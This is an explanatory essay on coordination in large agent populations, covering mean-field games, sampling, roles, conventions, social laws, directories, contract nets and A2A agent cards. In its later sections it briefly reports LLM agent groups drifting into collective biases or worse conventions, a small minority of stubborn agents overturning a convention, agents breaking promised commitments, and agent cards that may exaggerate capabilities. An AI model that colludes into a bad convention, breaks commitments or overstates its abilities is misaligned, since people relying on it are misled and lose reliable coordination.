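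Large groups of agents can do well when they only have to settle on a common choice. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and nobody tells the group to agree. With few exceptions, the whole group ended up using the same word, even in populations of thousands.

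Flint and colleagues simulated the largest groups. They measured how likely each of four older models was to choose each word after every possible set of five encounters, then used those probabilities in place of the model. The game is much simpler than most work because an agent only has to match whoever it meets next, and either word is equally good. Small groups varied in which word they settled on. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The outcome became easier to predict as the group grew, although the agents knew no more about each other.

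## Predicting the crowd instead of its members

An agent in a large group can try to predict how many others will take each action, instead of what each one will do. If the depot's northern charging area has room for 300 robots, robot A needs to know whether 250 or 350 are coming, but not which ones.

### Counting actions instead of listing them

Suppose 100 robots each choose to charge, deliver or wait. They have 3¹⁰⁰ joint actions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, because swapping what two robots do gives a different combination. If all that matters is how many robots do each thing, A can describe the group with three counts that add up to 100, such as 20 charging, 70 delivering and 10 waiting. There are only 5,151 of these count vectors. In general, n agents with m actions have

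(n + m − 1)! / (n! × (m − 1)!)

count vectors. With three actions, this grows roughly as n², while the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

Using counts loses nothing if the problem has anonymity, meaning that swapping two agents' actions doesn't change the outcome. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2017), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations*, require this only among agents with the same capabilities and preferences. They built it into interactive POMDPs, in which an agent plans by modelling the agents around it. In one of their examples, police have two troops to calm protests at three sites. The outcome at each site depends on how many peaceful and disruptive protesters are there, not on who they are. Their method also ignores actions that don't affect the outcome being considered, such as protesters moving between two sites when the outcome is at the third.

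| Problem | Other agents | Steps planned ahead | Original method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing protests | 5 | 3 | 41 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Controlling traffic lights | 5 | 3 | 7.5 hours | 13 seconds |
| Policing protests | 2,000 | 4 | Not feasible | 6 hours |
| Controlling traffic lights | 1,000 | 3 | Not feasible | 3.5 hours |
| Defending a base in a video game | 2,000 | 3 | Not feasible | 3 hours |

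Counting accounts for most of the speed-up with five agents. In the traffic problem, it cut the time from 7.5 hours to 23 seconds, and ignoring irrelevant actions saved another 10 seconds. For the largest groups, Sonu and colleagues also used a search technique that drops a plan as soon as another is provably better. In every case small enough for both methods, the plans had the same expected result.

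The best plan for the police depended on the size of the crowd. With up to 50 protesters, it sent one troop to each of two troubled sites. With more, it sent both troops to the same site, because one troop was no longer enough.

The planner still keeps a separate set of probabilities for each protester and uses them to calculate how likely each count is. Counting therefore greatly reduces the computation needed to work out the effects of a crowd's actions, but the planner still needs some basis for predicting those actions.

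### Why a larger group is easier to predict

Suppose the depot has a northern and a southern charging area, and each of n robots independently goes north with probability p. The share that goes north then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5/√n when p is one half.

| | 5 robots | 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number going north | 2.5 | 250 |
| Standard deviation in robots | 1.1 | 11.2 |
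| Standard deviation as a share of the group | 22% | 2.2% |
| Chance that more than 60% go north | 19% | About 3 in a million |

If the northern area has room for 60% of the robots, it overflows nearly one time in five in the small depot and almost never in the large one. In both depots, A's guess about any particular robot is no better than a coin toss. A could ask the other four robots in the small depot where they are going, but it could not keep asking 499 robots in the large one, where it has much less need to ask.

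The share becomes more predictable, but the typical error in the number of robots rises from about 1 to about 11. That would matter if each unexpected robot caused a separate problem, such as blocking a doorway. The calculation assumes that the robots choose independently. If they all follow the same signal, a large group can be as hard to predict as a single robot.

### Mean-field games

Robots that choose sensibly would avoid an area they expect to be full, so the share going north depends on what the robots expect that share to be. Mean-field games are a way of dealing with this circularity. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed them in the mid-2000s, at about the same time as Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, worked out a closely related method. It goes as follows:

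1. Each agent starts from a forecast of how the whole population will be distributed, and assumes that its own choice will not change this.
2. Each agent works out its best response to the forecast.
3. The responses together produce an actual distribution.
4. If the actual distribution matches the forecast, the group is in equilibrium. If not, the search continues with another forecast.

For example, suppose the robots are spread evenly along a corridor, with one charging area at each end. A robot's position x runs from 0 at the northern end to 1 at the southern end. It takes 10x minutes to drive north and 10(1 − x) minutes to drive south. If a share m of the robots goes north, the wait is 2m minutes there and 8(1 − m) minutes in the south, which has fewer chargers. A robot should go north if

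10x + 2m < 10(1 − x) + 8(1 − m), or x < 0.9 − 0.5m.

Because the robots are evenly spread, the share that actually goes north is 0.9 − 0.5m, where m is the share they all expect to go north. An expected share of 50% leads to an actual share of 65%. Expecting 65% leads to 57.5%, and expecting 57.5% leads to about 61%. Repeating this leads to 60%, the only forecast that matches the result. Each robot then needs only its own position and one number about the group.

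Huang and colleagues study agents that keep adjusting what they do over time. In simplified form, with one type of agent, their model has three parts:

- **Movement:** dx = f(x, u, μ) dt + σ dw
- **Cost:** J(u, μ) = the expected total of L(x, u, μ) over time
- **Consistency:** μ = the distribution of x when every agent uses the u that minimises J(u, μ)

Here x is an agent's state, such as its position, u is the action it chooses, and μ is the distribution of all the agents' states at each moment. The function f describes how the agent's state changes, L is its cost per unit of time, and σ dw is random noise. To find the best u, an agent works backwards from the end of the period, because its best action now depends on what it will do later. To find μ, we work forwards from the agents' starting states. Each calculation needs the result of the other, so a solution is a u and a μ that are consistent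 with each other.

Huang and colleagues prove that such a pair exists if the functions are smooth enough and the gain is limited. The gain is roughly how strongly the population reacts to a change in the forecast. In the corridor it is 0.5, because raising the forecast by one percentage point lowers the share of robots that go north by half a percentage point.

### How accurate the approximation is

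A real group has a finite number of agents, so its outcome will differ somewhat from the forecast. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) reports that the error in earlier mean-field methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of agents. The error would be ten times smaller with 500 robots than with 5.

In the corridor example, if the robots are at random positions instead of evenly spread, the share going north typically differs from 60% by about 22 percentage points with 5 robots and 2.2 with 500. A robot comparing the two trips would then typically misjudge the difference by about 2 minutes in the small depot and 13 seconds in the large one. Finding out what the other robots are doing is therefore useful in the small depot, but a robot in the large one gains almost nothing from it.

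The error shrinks in this way only under certain conditions:

- Each agent's effect on the others has to shrink as the group grows, so that no individual remains important.
- The random events that affect different agents have to be independent.
- The agents have to belong to a limited number of types, and each type's share of the group has to settle down as the group grows.
- A small change in the distribution has to have a small effect. If the wait jumped from nothing to an hour once 60% of the robots went north, being wrong about one robot could be costly.

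An equilibrium may also not be the best outcome for the group, because each robot ignores the waiting it causes for others. In the corridor, the average robot spends 4.60 minutes driving and waiting when 60% go north, but would spend 4.55 minutes if 65% did. Huang, Caines and Malhamé studied a cooperative version in *Social Certainty Equivalence in Mean Field LQG Control*, in which the agents minimise their total cost. Each agent uses only its own state and a function computed in advance, and the result approaches the best possible total as the group grows. The depot could do the same by telling every robot to go north if x is below 0.65.

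### Learning about the group from a sample

When nobody can calculate a forecast in advance, an agent can estimate one from a sample, as pollsters do. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2019) applies this to simulated firefighters that cannot communicate and sometimes leave to refill their tanks. Each firefighter has to predict which of the others are present as well as what they will do. With 40 others, there are more than a trillion combinations of who is present and who is away, so a firefighter models only a sample of its neighbours of each type. If it predicts that 6 of the 20 ground firefighters it models are refilling, it assumes that 30% of all the ground firefighters are.

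A system has to model 34 out of 50 neighbours to estimate the true share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. It has to model 83 out of 500, or 97 out of 5,000, for the same accuracy. Sampling therefore saves only about a third of the modelling in a group of 50, but 98% in a group of 5,000.

Eck and colleagues tested the method in five settings with up to 50 agents. Each firefighter had 5 seconds to plan, or 20 in the most complex setting. Modelling fewer neighbours improved results in four of the five settings, because the firefighters had time to simulate more possible futures. It worsened them in the simplest setting, where the firefighters could simulate enough futures even while modelling everyone. An agent may therefore do better by modelling fewer of the others when planning time is short. Agents could leave and return in these tests, but no new ones joined.

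Agents can also use samples when they learn by trial and error. In the method of Anand and colleagues, a coordinator guides n identical local agents. They learn what to do in a smaller system with k local agents. In the full system, the coordinator then looks at k randomly chosen local agents at each step, and each local agent looks at k − 1 others. The guaranteed limit on how far the result falls short of the best possible one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so quadrupling k roughly halves that limit, however large n is.

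This describes how fast the gap shrinks, but the guarantee can be very loose for small samples. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and each reward counts for 10% less than the one a step earlier, so the highest possible total is 10. If each agent has two actions and each local agent has two possible states, the guaranteed gap in a very large group falls below 10 only when k reaches about 1,500. With smaller samples, the guarantee is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 10 anyway. The method may still work well, and in the researchers' simulations, results improved steadily as k increased.

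The model also leaves out much of what makes the depot difficult. The coordinator's state affects the local agents, but they do not directly affect one another, so no robot can take a bay that another needs. In *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) allow agents to affect one another to different degrees. Each agent samples others in proportion to how strongly they affect it. In one of their examples, warehouse robots affect only those within a certain distance, so each robot samples only its neighbours. The gap again shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. Huang, Caines and Malhamé had already extended mean-field games in a similar way in *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle*, where each agent gives different weights to others depending on where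 they are.

Sometimes the local agents cannot see one another. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) study a coordinator that sees k local agents at a time, while each local agent sees only itself and the coordinator. The best plan for the whole group may depend on information that none of them has, so the method aims for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither the coordinator nor the local agents can gain much by changing alone. The two sides take turns improving their behaviour until they reach this point. The remaining error is again roughly proportional to 1/√k.

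This is a weaker guarantee because an equilibrium can be a bad outcome. Suppose a coordinator always broadcasts the same message and the robots always ignore it. Neither side gains by changing alone, even if everyone would be better off with the coordinator sending useful messages and the robots following them.

### When individuals still matter

Counts, mean-field forecasts and samples all treat agents of the same type as interchangeable, so they work less well when a group has many types. The 100 robots with three actions have 5,151 count vectors if they are all alike, about 1.8 million if there are two types of 50, and about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ if there are ten types of 10. If every robot is different, counting doesn't reduce the number of cases at all. A depot of 500 identical robots could therefore be easier to plan for than a depot of 100 robots of many makes.

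Predicting the crowd also requires each agent to have little influence. In a depot of 500 robots, one that breaks down in the only corridor to the northern area can stop all the others from getting there, even though it is 0.2% of the fleet. A random sample of 83 robots would include it one time in six. A planner can handle this by modelling a few important agents individually and using an aggregate for the rest, much as the learning methods above treat the coordinator separately from the local agents.

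### When a shared forecast defeats itself

A forecast can also be wrong because everyone acts on it. Suppose the waits in the corridor are ten times as long, at 20m minutes in the north and 80(1 − m) minutes in the south. A robot should now go north if x < 4.5 − 5m. A forecast that 75% will go north still comes true. But if the depot tells every robot to expect 74%, then 80% go north. If the depot uses each result as its next forecast, 50% go north the next time, then all of them, then none, and the robots keep alternating between all and none. This happens even though each robot responds sensibly and the first forecast was off by only one percentage point.

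The gain is now 5, so the robots' response magnifies any error in the forecast. The depot could prevent the swings by moving its forecast only a fifth of the way towards each new result. Starting from 74%, the next forecasts would be 75.2% and 74.96%, getting closer to 75% each time.

The best-known example of a self-defeating forecast is the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a version in which 100 people each decide every week whether to go to the bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot consult one another and know only how many people came in past weeks. A forecast that they all share will be wrong, because if they all expect 50 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 70, nobody goes.

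Arthur simulated what happens when people use different forecasts. Each simulated person received a few simple rules at random, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. On average, about 60% of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people and 40% predicted more, even though individuals kept switching rules. If too many people expected a crowd for a while, attendance fell, low forecasts proved accurate, and more people went.

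This depends on the rules being varied enough. Arthur notes that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, he notes that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the problem as the Minority Game in 1997. In its usual form, players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win.

Some evenings will still be crowded when attendance averages 60. If each person independently went with probability 0.6, more than 60 would turn up in 46% of weeks. Robots running identical software could avoid the swings and most of the crowding if each drew a random number to decide where to go. Suppose the northern area has room for 60% of the robots and each goes there with probability 0.55. The area would overflow 26% of the time in a depot of 5 robots, but only about 1% of the time in a depot of 500.

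## Roles and conventions as substitutes for knowing individuals

When robot A meets robot B head-on in a narrow aisle, A has to predict what B in particular will do, even if the two have never met before. A forecast of how many robots will go north doesn't help with this. A can predict B's move if it knows B's role, or if robots in the depot have a usual way of passing each other.

### What a role replaces

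A role is a position with known duties that anyone with the right training or equipment can fill. Suppose robot B is the clearer for aisle 12, meaning it removes fallen boxes there. The table compares what A could learn by tracking B with what A can infer from B's role.

| | From tracking B | From knowing B's role |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take the box at shelf 9 to dock 4 | Keep aisle 12 clear |
| Capabilities | Lifts 43 kg, but its left wheel slips | Lifts at least 40 kg |
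| Activity | At shelf 9, turning north | Somewhere in aisle 12, probably moving a box |

A learns less about B from its role than from knowing it individually, but A has much less to learn and the information stays accurate for longer. If the depot has six roles, A needs six descriptions whether there are 50 robots or 500, and they stay correct when one robot takes over from another. A still has to recognise which role B holds, perhaps from a coloured light.

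### Strangers in an emergency department

Hospitals depend on roles because shift work keeps changing who works with whom. Valentine and Edmondson (2015), in *Team Scaffolds*, studied a hospital emergency department before and after it reorganised its staff. The department's main roles were nurses, residents (junior doctors) and attendings (senior doctors).

Before the change, each patient's chart lay on a counter. Any free nurse picked it up, did the nursing work and put it back for any free resident, who later left it for any free attending. Roles let strangers treat a patient together, but staff said they often did not know who their partners were or where to find them.

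The department then divided itself into four pods, each with its own beds, computers and queue of patients. A pod typically had one attending, one or two residents and three nurses, who were jointly responsible for its queue. Staff joined a pod more or less at random for each shift, and a pod's entire staff could change within five hours. The researchers sometimes saw people introduce themselves after working together for an hour.

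Valentine and Edmondson compared records from about six months before the change and a year after it, covering 620 staff.

| Daily average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time a patient spent in the department | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Colleagues each person shared patients with | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients shared with each of those colleagues | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Patients | 251 | 321 |
| Staff | 75 | 81 |

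Patients left about three hours sooner, even though there were more patients per staff member. Death rates did not change significantly. A statistical analysis linked 38% of the improvement to people having fewer partners.

The study suggests that strangers work better together when they fill a small set of roles and share responsibility for the same patients. It does not compare having roles with having none, because the three roles existed before and after the change. The evidence comes from one hospital department that had been performing especially badly, and there was no comparison group. The redesign also standardised procedures and added computer alerts for long waits and unfinished orders, which may explain part of the improvement.

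### Writing roles into software

Designers of agent systems can write roles down in a form that programs can read. One well-known scheme is MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced in 2002. A MOISE+ specification has three parts:

- **Structure:** the roles, how many agents can hold each one, and the links between them, such as who has authority over whom.
- **Goals:** the group's goals, broken down into smaller ones and bundled into "missions" that an agent can commit to.
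- **Duties:** which missions the holder of each role must or may take on.

For the depot, the specification could require exactly one clearer per aisle, give a dispatcher authority over the carriers, and oblige each clearer to keep its aisle free. A carrier that finds a fallen box would then know that removing it is the clearer's job, without knowing which robot is the clearer.

Assigned roles do not always help. They made little difference when teams of language models built games for Anthropic. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, agents that could choose where to look specialised in particular types of flaw without being told to. But other agents can rely on a specialist of this kind only if they find out that it has specialised.

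### Conventions and norms

A role sets out the duties of one position, while a convention covers everyone in a certain kind of situation. In his 1969 book *Convention*, David Lewis defined it as a regular way of behaving in a situation that keeps coming up. In simplified form, it must be common knowledge in the group that:

1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone prefers to follow it as long as the others do, though a different regularity would also have worked.

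Suppose A and B meet head-on and each can keep right or left. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they block each other.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 100 points each | −50 points each |
| **A keeps left** | −50 points each | 100 points each |

If both choose at random, each scores 25 on average. If A thinks B will keep right with probability p, A's expected score is 150p − 50 for keeping right and 100 − 150p for keeping left, so A should keep right whenever p is above one half. In a depot where 90% of robots keep right, A can expect 85 points for keeping right and −35 for keeping left. All A needs to know about B is that it is a robot from this depot.

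A norm adds a demand, often backed by a penalty. Suppose the depot tells robots to stop charging at 80% when others are waiting. A robot that charges to 100% gains 10 points whatever the others do, so expecting them to obey gives it no reason to do the same. If the depot catches one offence in five, the penalty must exceed 50 points to make cheating unprofitable. A convention such as keeping right needs no penalty, because a robot that keeps left when the others keep right mostly hurts itself. Some rules are both conventions and norms. Police fine drivers for using the wrong side of the road, but drivers would want to keep to the same side as everyone else even without the fine.

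### Traffic laws for robots

A designer can choose rules for robots before they start work. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, call such rules social laws. One of their examples was a Stanford project to fill a building with about 100 robots, each programmed by a different person. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they will avoid head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller.

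They also proved what several stricter laws could guarantee for robots that move one cell at a time on a square grid. Under the simplest law, every robot follows one fixed loop through all the cells. No robots collide, but on a 600-by-600 grid, a robot may need almost 360,000 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

A better law lets each robot cross the grid from one bottom corner to the opposite top corner by any of the shortest routes, and then return along the edges. It guarantees that each robot can reach any target within four times the width of the grid, or 2,400 steps, as long as there are fewer than 600 robots. Robots that left the corner at different times are always at different distances from it, so they can't be in the same cell while crossing, and they don't need sensors. This law would let 500 robots share the grid without knowing anything about each other.

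A good law restricts robots enough that they can predict each other but still lets them reach their targets. Such laws can be hard to find. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it lets every agent get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law in polynomial time, but no known method can find one in polynomial time in every case. The problem is easier under certain restrictions, such as when an agent consists of separate parts that each depend on only a few laws.

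This difficulty depends on how many states one robot can be in, not on how many robots there are. The designer has to solve the problem only once, unless the robots' abilities change. By contrast, keeping up with every individual is ongoing work that grows with the group.

The guarantees assume that every robot obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that when different people design the agents, some of them may find it irrational to obey a particular law. This is a bigger problem for the charging limit than for keeping right.

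### Conventions without a designer

Language models can also develop conventions by themselves, as they did in the word game of Flint and colleagues. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used an earlier version of that game, in which agents had the same short memory but chose from ten letters. Agents in groups of 24 played in pairs, and each scored 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

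With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter. With three of the models, this happened within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in about the same number of rounds.

The agents' behaviour after their first encounter helps explain this. In tests with two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that happened to be slightly more common therefore matched more often and gained more users.

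Luck only partly determined which letter became the convention. Llama 3.1 agents showed no significant preference between Q and M in their first two choices, so testing one agent with no history would not have revealed a bias. By the third choice, however, they picked M 56% of the time. They reacted differently to the same history when the letters were swapped, and this small difference grew until M usually became the convention.

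### Agreement in groups of up to 1,000

In the letter game, each agent saw only a few encounters. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested what happens when every agent can see the whole group. Half the agents started with one meaningless opinion and half with another. One agent at a time then received a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again. The agents had no memory and gained nothing by agreeing. A group counted as coordinated only if all its members ended up with the same opinion.

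For almost all of the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion roughly followed one formula:

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, an agent joins the larger side 60% of the time when β is 1 and 83% of the time when β is 4.

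Even if all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of n agents therefore has about n × e^(−2β) dissenters on average, and unanimity becomes unlikely once this number exceeds one. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so they reached this point at a smaller group size.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements with newer models but used a milder test. The test was the size at which a group would no longer keep any lasting majority, which happens when β falls below 1.

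| Model | Size at which unanimity fails (De Marzo and colleagues) | Size at which any lasting majority fails (*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | Not tested (about 1,600 for Llama 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | Not tested | No limit found |
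| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | No limit found |

Whether a model's agents count as coordinated depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-chat had a β of about 1.9 at every group size. According to the formula, about 97% of its agents would agree however large the group was, but it would fail the unanimity test above about 45 agents. Whether 97% is enough depends on the task. If 3% of robots kept left while the rest kept right, about 6% of head-on meetings would go wrong, which might be tolerable for slow delivery robots but not for fast ones.

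GPT-4o's limit seems to come from how it handles a long list. When the prompt also gave the number of agents on each side, its β stopped falling as the group grew. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* concludes that the older models misread long lists. That may not be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o could tell which opinion was more common when asked only that. It may be able to count opinions but fail to do so when choosing its own. In either case, two numbers about the group were more useful to it than a list of every member's opinion.

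The task was much simpler than most teamwork. De Marzo told Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) that the results show "a basic ingredient" of cooperation, but do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

### When nobody does the job

A can tell from B's role what B should be doing, but not whether B has broken down. The hospital had this problem before it introduced pods. One nurse recalled that a lab test might take 30 minutes or two and a half hours and nobody was keeping track, though Valentine and Edmondson warn that such memories of the old system may be biased. In the pods, people asked one another for updates and reminded colleagues about unfinished work. This didn't always work. One attending repeatedly asked a nurse for tests, and two hours later nothing had happened.

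Roles therefore greatly reduce the number of individuals that need to be checked on, but not to zero. Staff in the pods shared patients with about 13 colleagues a day, out of roughly 80 in the department. Robot A could check on even fewer, because it only needs to find out what the clearer of aisle 12 is doing if a box is still in A's way.

### Bad conventions and determined minorities

A group can also settle on the wrong convention. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes three ways the groups in Flint and colleagues' word game departed from what their members would choose alone. Some groups amplified a slight preference, some developed a preference that no member started with, and some settled on the word their members had liked less. This did no harm in the word game, but the same process could establish a worse rule.

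A bad convention can be hard to leave. Suppose the robots would earn 120 points each if they all kept left, because the depot's doors open that way, but they all keep right and earn 100. A robot that switches alone gets −50. Switching is worthwhile only if a robot expects at least 47% of the others to keep left, so none gains by going first. A public announcement can get everyone to switch at once, as when Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967.

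Discussion can help when there is a correct answer to find. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, the groups became more accurate, and agents with the correct answer had the most influence. On political statements, which have no agreed answer, group opinion often drifted politically to the right. Groups may therefore be most at risk of drifting when nothing in the task shows them that they are wrong.

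A few stubborn agents can sometimes overturn a convention. After a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. With Llama 3 70B, 2% of the group, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to change the weaker convention. With Llama 2 70B, changing the stronger convention took 67% of the group. An earlier laboratory experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

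The risk depends on the model and on the convention, so a designer could test both and choose a convention that is hard to overturn. These agents were vulnerable because they copied whatever had worked in their last few encounters, so fixing the rule in the robots' software would protect it further. But a fixed rule would also prevent a well-meaning minority from correcting a bad convention.

### Situations without a convention

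Agents have no convention for a situation they have never faced. If two robots with no shared history must choose the same one of ten meeting points, they will match only 10% of the time by guessing. The letter game shows that agents can learn to match, but only after many failures. These failures are acceptable when robots are choosing where to swap parcels, but not when they are avoiding collisions at high speed. A convention also can't develop for an emergency that happens only once.

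Roles still give people a starting point in unfamiliar situations. Valentine and Edmondson cite earlier studies of firefighters, trauma teams and film crews, in which people had closely defined roles but had to improvise within them. The same was true in the pods. When a new patient needed a bed, the nurses, residents and attending had to agree on which of their patients was well enough to leave. They had no rule for choosing the patient, but they knew who had to take part in the decision. Robots could have a similar general rule, such as stopping and asking the dispatcher, which would work as long as few robots needed help at once.

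## Directories and shared records

A robot that asks the dispatcher needs to know only whom to ask, not the answer. A large group can use this approach more widely if it keeps a directory that members can consult to find out who knows or can do what.

### Transactive memory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner described the human version in 1987 and called it transactive memory. *Hivemind* (2026) summarises it as a shared awareness of who knows what, which members of a group develop so that they can take a question to the right person without everyone having to know everything.

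Suppose each robot in the depot of 500 knows 50 facts about the place where it works. Robot A would have to store 24,950 facts to know everything the others know, but only 499 entries to know which robot to ask about each place. If a central directory holds those entries, A only has to know how to reach the directory.

In 1991, Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested 118 people who had been dating for at least three months. Each person studied material with either their own partner or a stranger from another couple, without talking, and then took a memory test alone. Couples remembered more than pairs of strangers, presumably because each partner could guess which topics the other would remember. When the researchers assigned topics to each person, the strangers did better than the couples. An explicit division of topics therefore removed the advantage of knowing one's partner, and may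 have clashed with the division the couples already had.

Human teams have to keep their directories up to date, and *Hivemind* notes that this upkeep stops as workloads increase. Software can do some of this work automatically. The system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) keeps a profile of each AI agent and a record of how teams have worked together, and uses both to assign tasks.

### Matchmakers and brokers

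Earlier agent systems often gave the directory to a separate program, called a middle agent. Sycara, Klusch and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamic Service Matchmaking Among Agents in Open Information Environments*, describe how one kind, a matchmaker, works:

1. Agents that offer a service send the matchmaker a description of what they can do.
2. The matchmaker stores the descriptions.
3. An agent that needs help asks for agents with certain capabilities.
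4. The matchmaker returns the descriptions that fit.

The agent that needs help then contacts one of the others itself. A broker instead passes the request on and brings back the result.

If robot A needs another robot to move a 60 kg crate, arranging this through either a matchmaker or a broker takes four messages, whether the depot has 5 robots or 500. With a matchmaker, these are A's question, the answer, A's request to robot B and B's report that the job is done. A broker handles all four messages and a matchmaker only two, so a broker would become overloaded sooner. If the only middle agent breaks down, no robot can find a new helper. Several copies would reduce that risk, but the depot would have to keep them consistent.

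A also has to describe the job in terms the directory recognises. If A asks for a "lifter" and B registered as a "carrier", a simple matchmaker will miss B. Sycara and colleagues note that agents built by different people may be unable to understand each other at all.

Keeping a directory up to date takes much less communication than maintaining one-to-one understanding. If each of 500 robots changes its activity once a minute, reporting every change to a directory takes 500 messages a minute, while reporting it to all the other robots takes 249,500. A directory that lists only capabilities would need far fewer updates.

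### Asking for bids

The contract net protocol, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed for dividing work among programs, does not need a stored directory. It has three main steps:

1. **Announce:** A tells the other robots that it has a crate to move.
2. **Bid:** Robots that want the job reply with an offer, such as "done in four minutes".
3. **Award:** A chooses the best offer and tells the bidders.

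Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) stress that each agent decides for itself whether to bid, after considering whether it can do the job and at what price or quality. A only needs to know beforehand how to reach the other agents and how to describe the job. The bids give A some one-to-one understanding on demand. A learns how soon B could do this job, uses the information once and can then forget it. The information is current because B checks its own battery and workload before bidding.

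Asking for bids can take many messages. In the version that *ContractNetInitiator* documents for JADE, a toolkit for building agents, robots can also refuse or reply that they did not understand. If A contacts every other robot privately, all of them reply and half of them bid, a job takes 11 messages in the depot of 5 and about 1,250 in the depot of 500, including one answer to each bidder and a final report from the winner. In the large depot, this takes fewer messages than having all the robots report every change to one another only if there are fewer than about 200 jobs a minute. A could avoid most of these messages by using a loudspeaker and asking only robots in nearby aisles to bid.

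Bids can also go wrong when several auctions overlap. If B offers to do two jobs in four minutes each and wins both, it will finish one late. If it waits for the result of one bid before making the other, it may miss a job it could have done. Sandholm's *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* extends the protocol to handle this problem and large numbers of messages, and tests it on delivery companies' vehicle routes. No version can guarantee that a bidder does what it promised, and broken promises were a common cause of failure in CooperBench.

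### Agent cards

AI agents from different companies can now describe themselves in a common format. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google released in 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed location on its website. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the card is a file with the agent's identity, capabilities, address and login method. The protocol does not reveal the agent's tools, memory, model or plans. An agent that hands over a task sees only the task's status, messages and results. The card therefore supplies the capabilities part of one-to-one understanding, and the task's status gives a little information about the other agent's activity.

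| Method | What A has to know first | Messages per job, 5 robots | Messages per job, 500 robots | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker | How to reach the matchmaker and describe the job | 4 | 4 | B's description is out of date |
| Broker | How to reach the broker and describe the job | 4 | 4 | Too many requests pass through the broker |
| Contract net | How to reach the other robots and describe the job | 11 | About 1,250 | Too many bids arrive |
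| Agent card on B's website | B's web address | 4 | 4 | A has never heard of B |

The four messages for an agent card are A's request for the card, the card, the job and the result. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* acknowledges that this method reduces the problem to finding the agent's web domain. It also describes registries, which collect many cards and work like a matchmaker's directory.

For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026), Lane searched 22,341 web addresses for agent cards in July 2026, using a catalogue of companies that offer software services. About 20,000 addresses responded, but only 65 providers had published a card. Ten of the 65 cards met every structural requirement, and 41 broke at least one important one. Fifteen were at an address that the protocol had abandoned a year earlier, where a program following the current version would not look. The survey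 covered public websites, so it does not show how companies use cards internally. It also checked only the format, so a card that passed could still exaggerate what its agent can do.

### Searching a long directory

A language model can read every agent's card in a small registry, but each added card gives it more tokens to read. In *SSR*, Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026) compared reading every card with using a keyword search to shortlist cards first. Given all 1,000 artificial cards, GPT-4o-mini read about 64,000 tokens and chose the right agent 97.6% of the time. Given a shortlist of ten, it read 767 tokens and chose the right agent every time.

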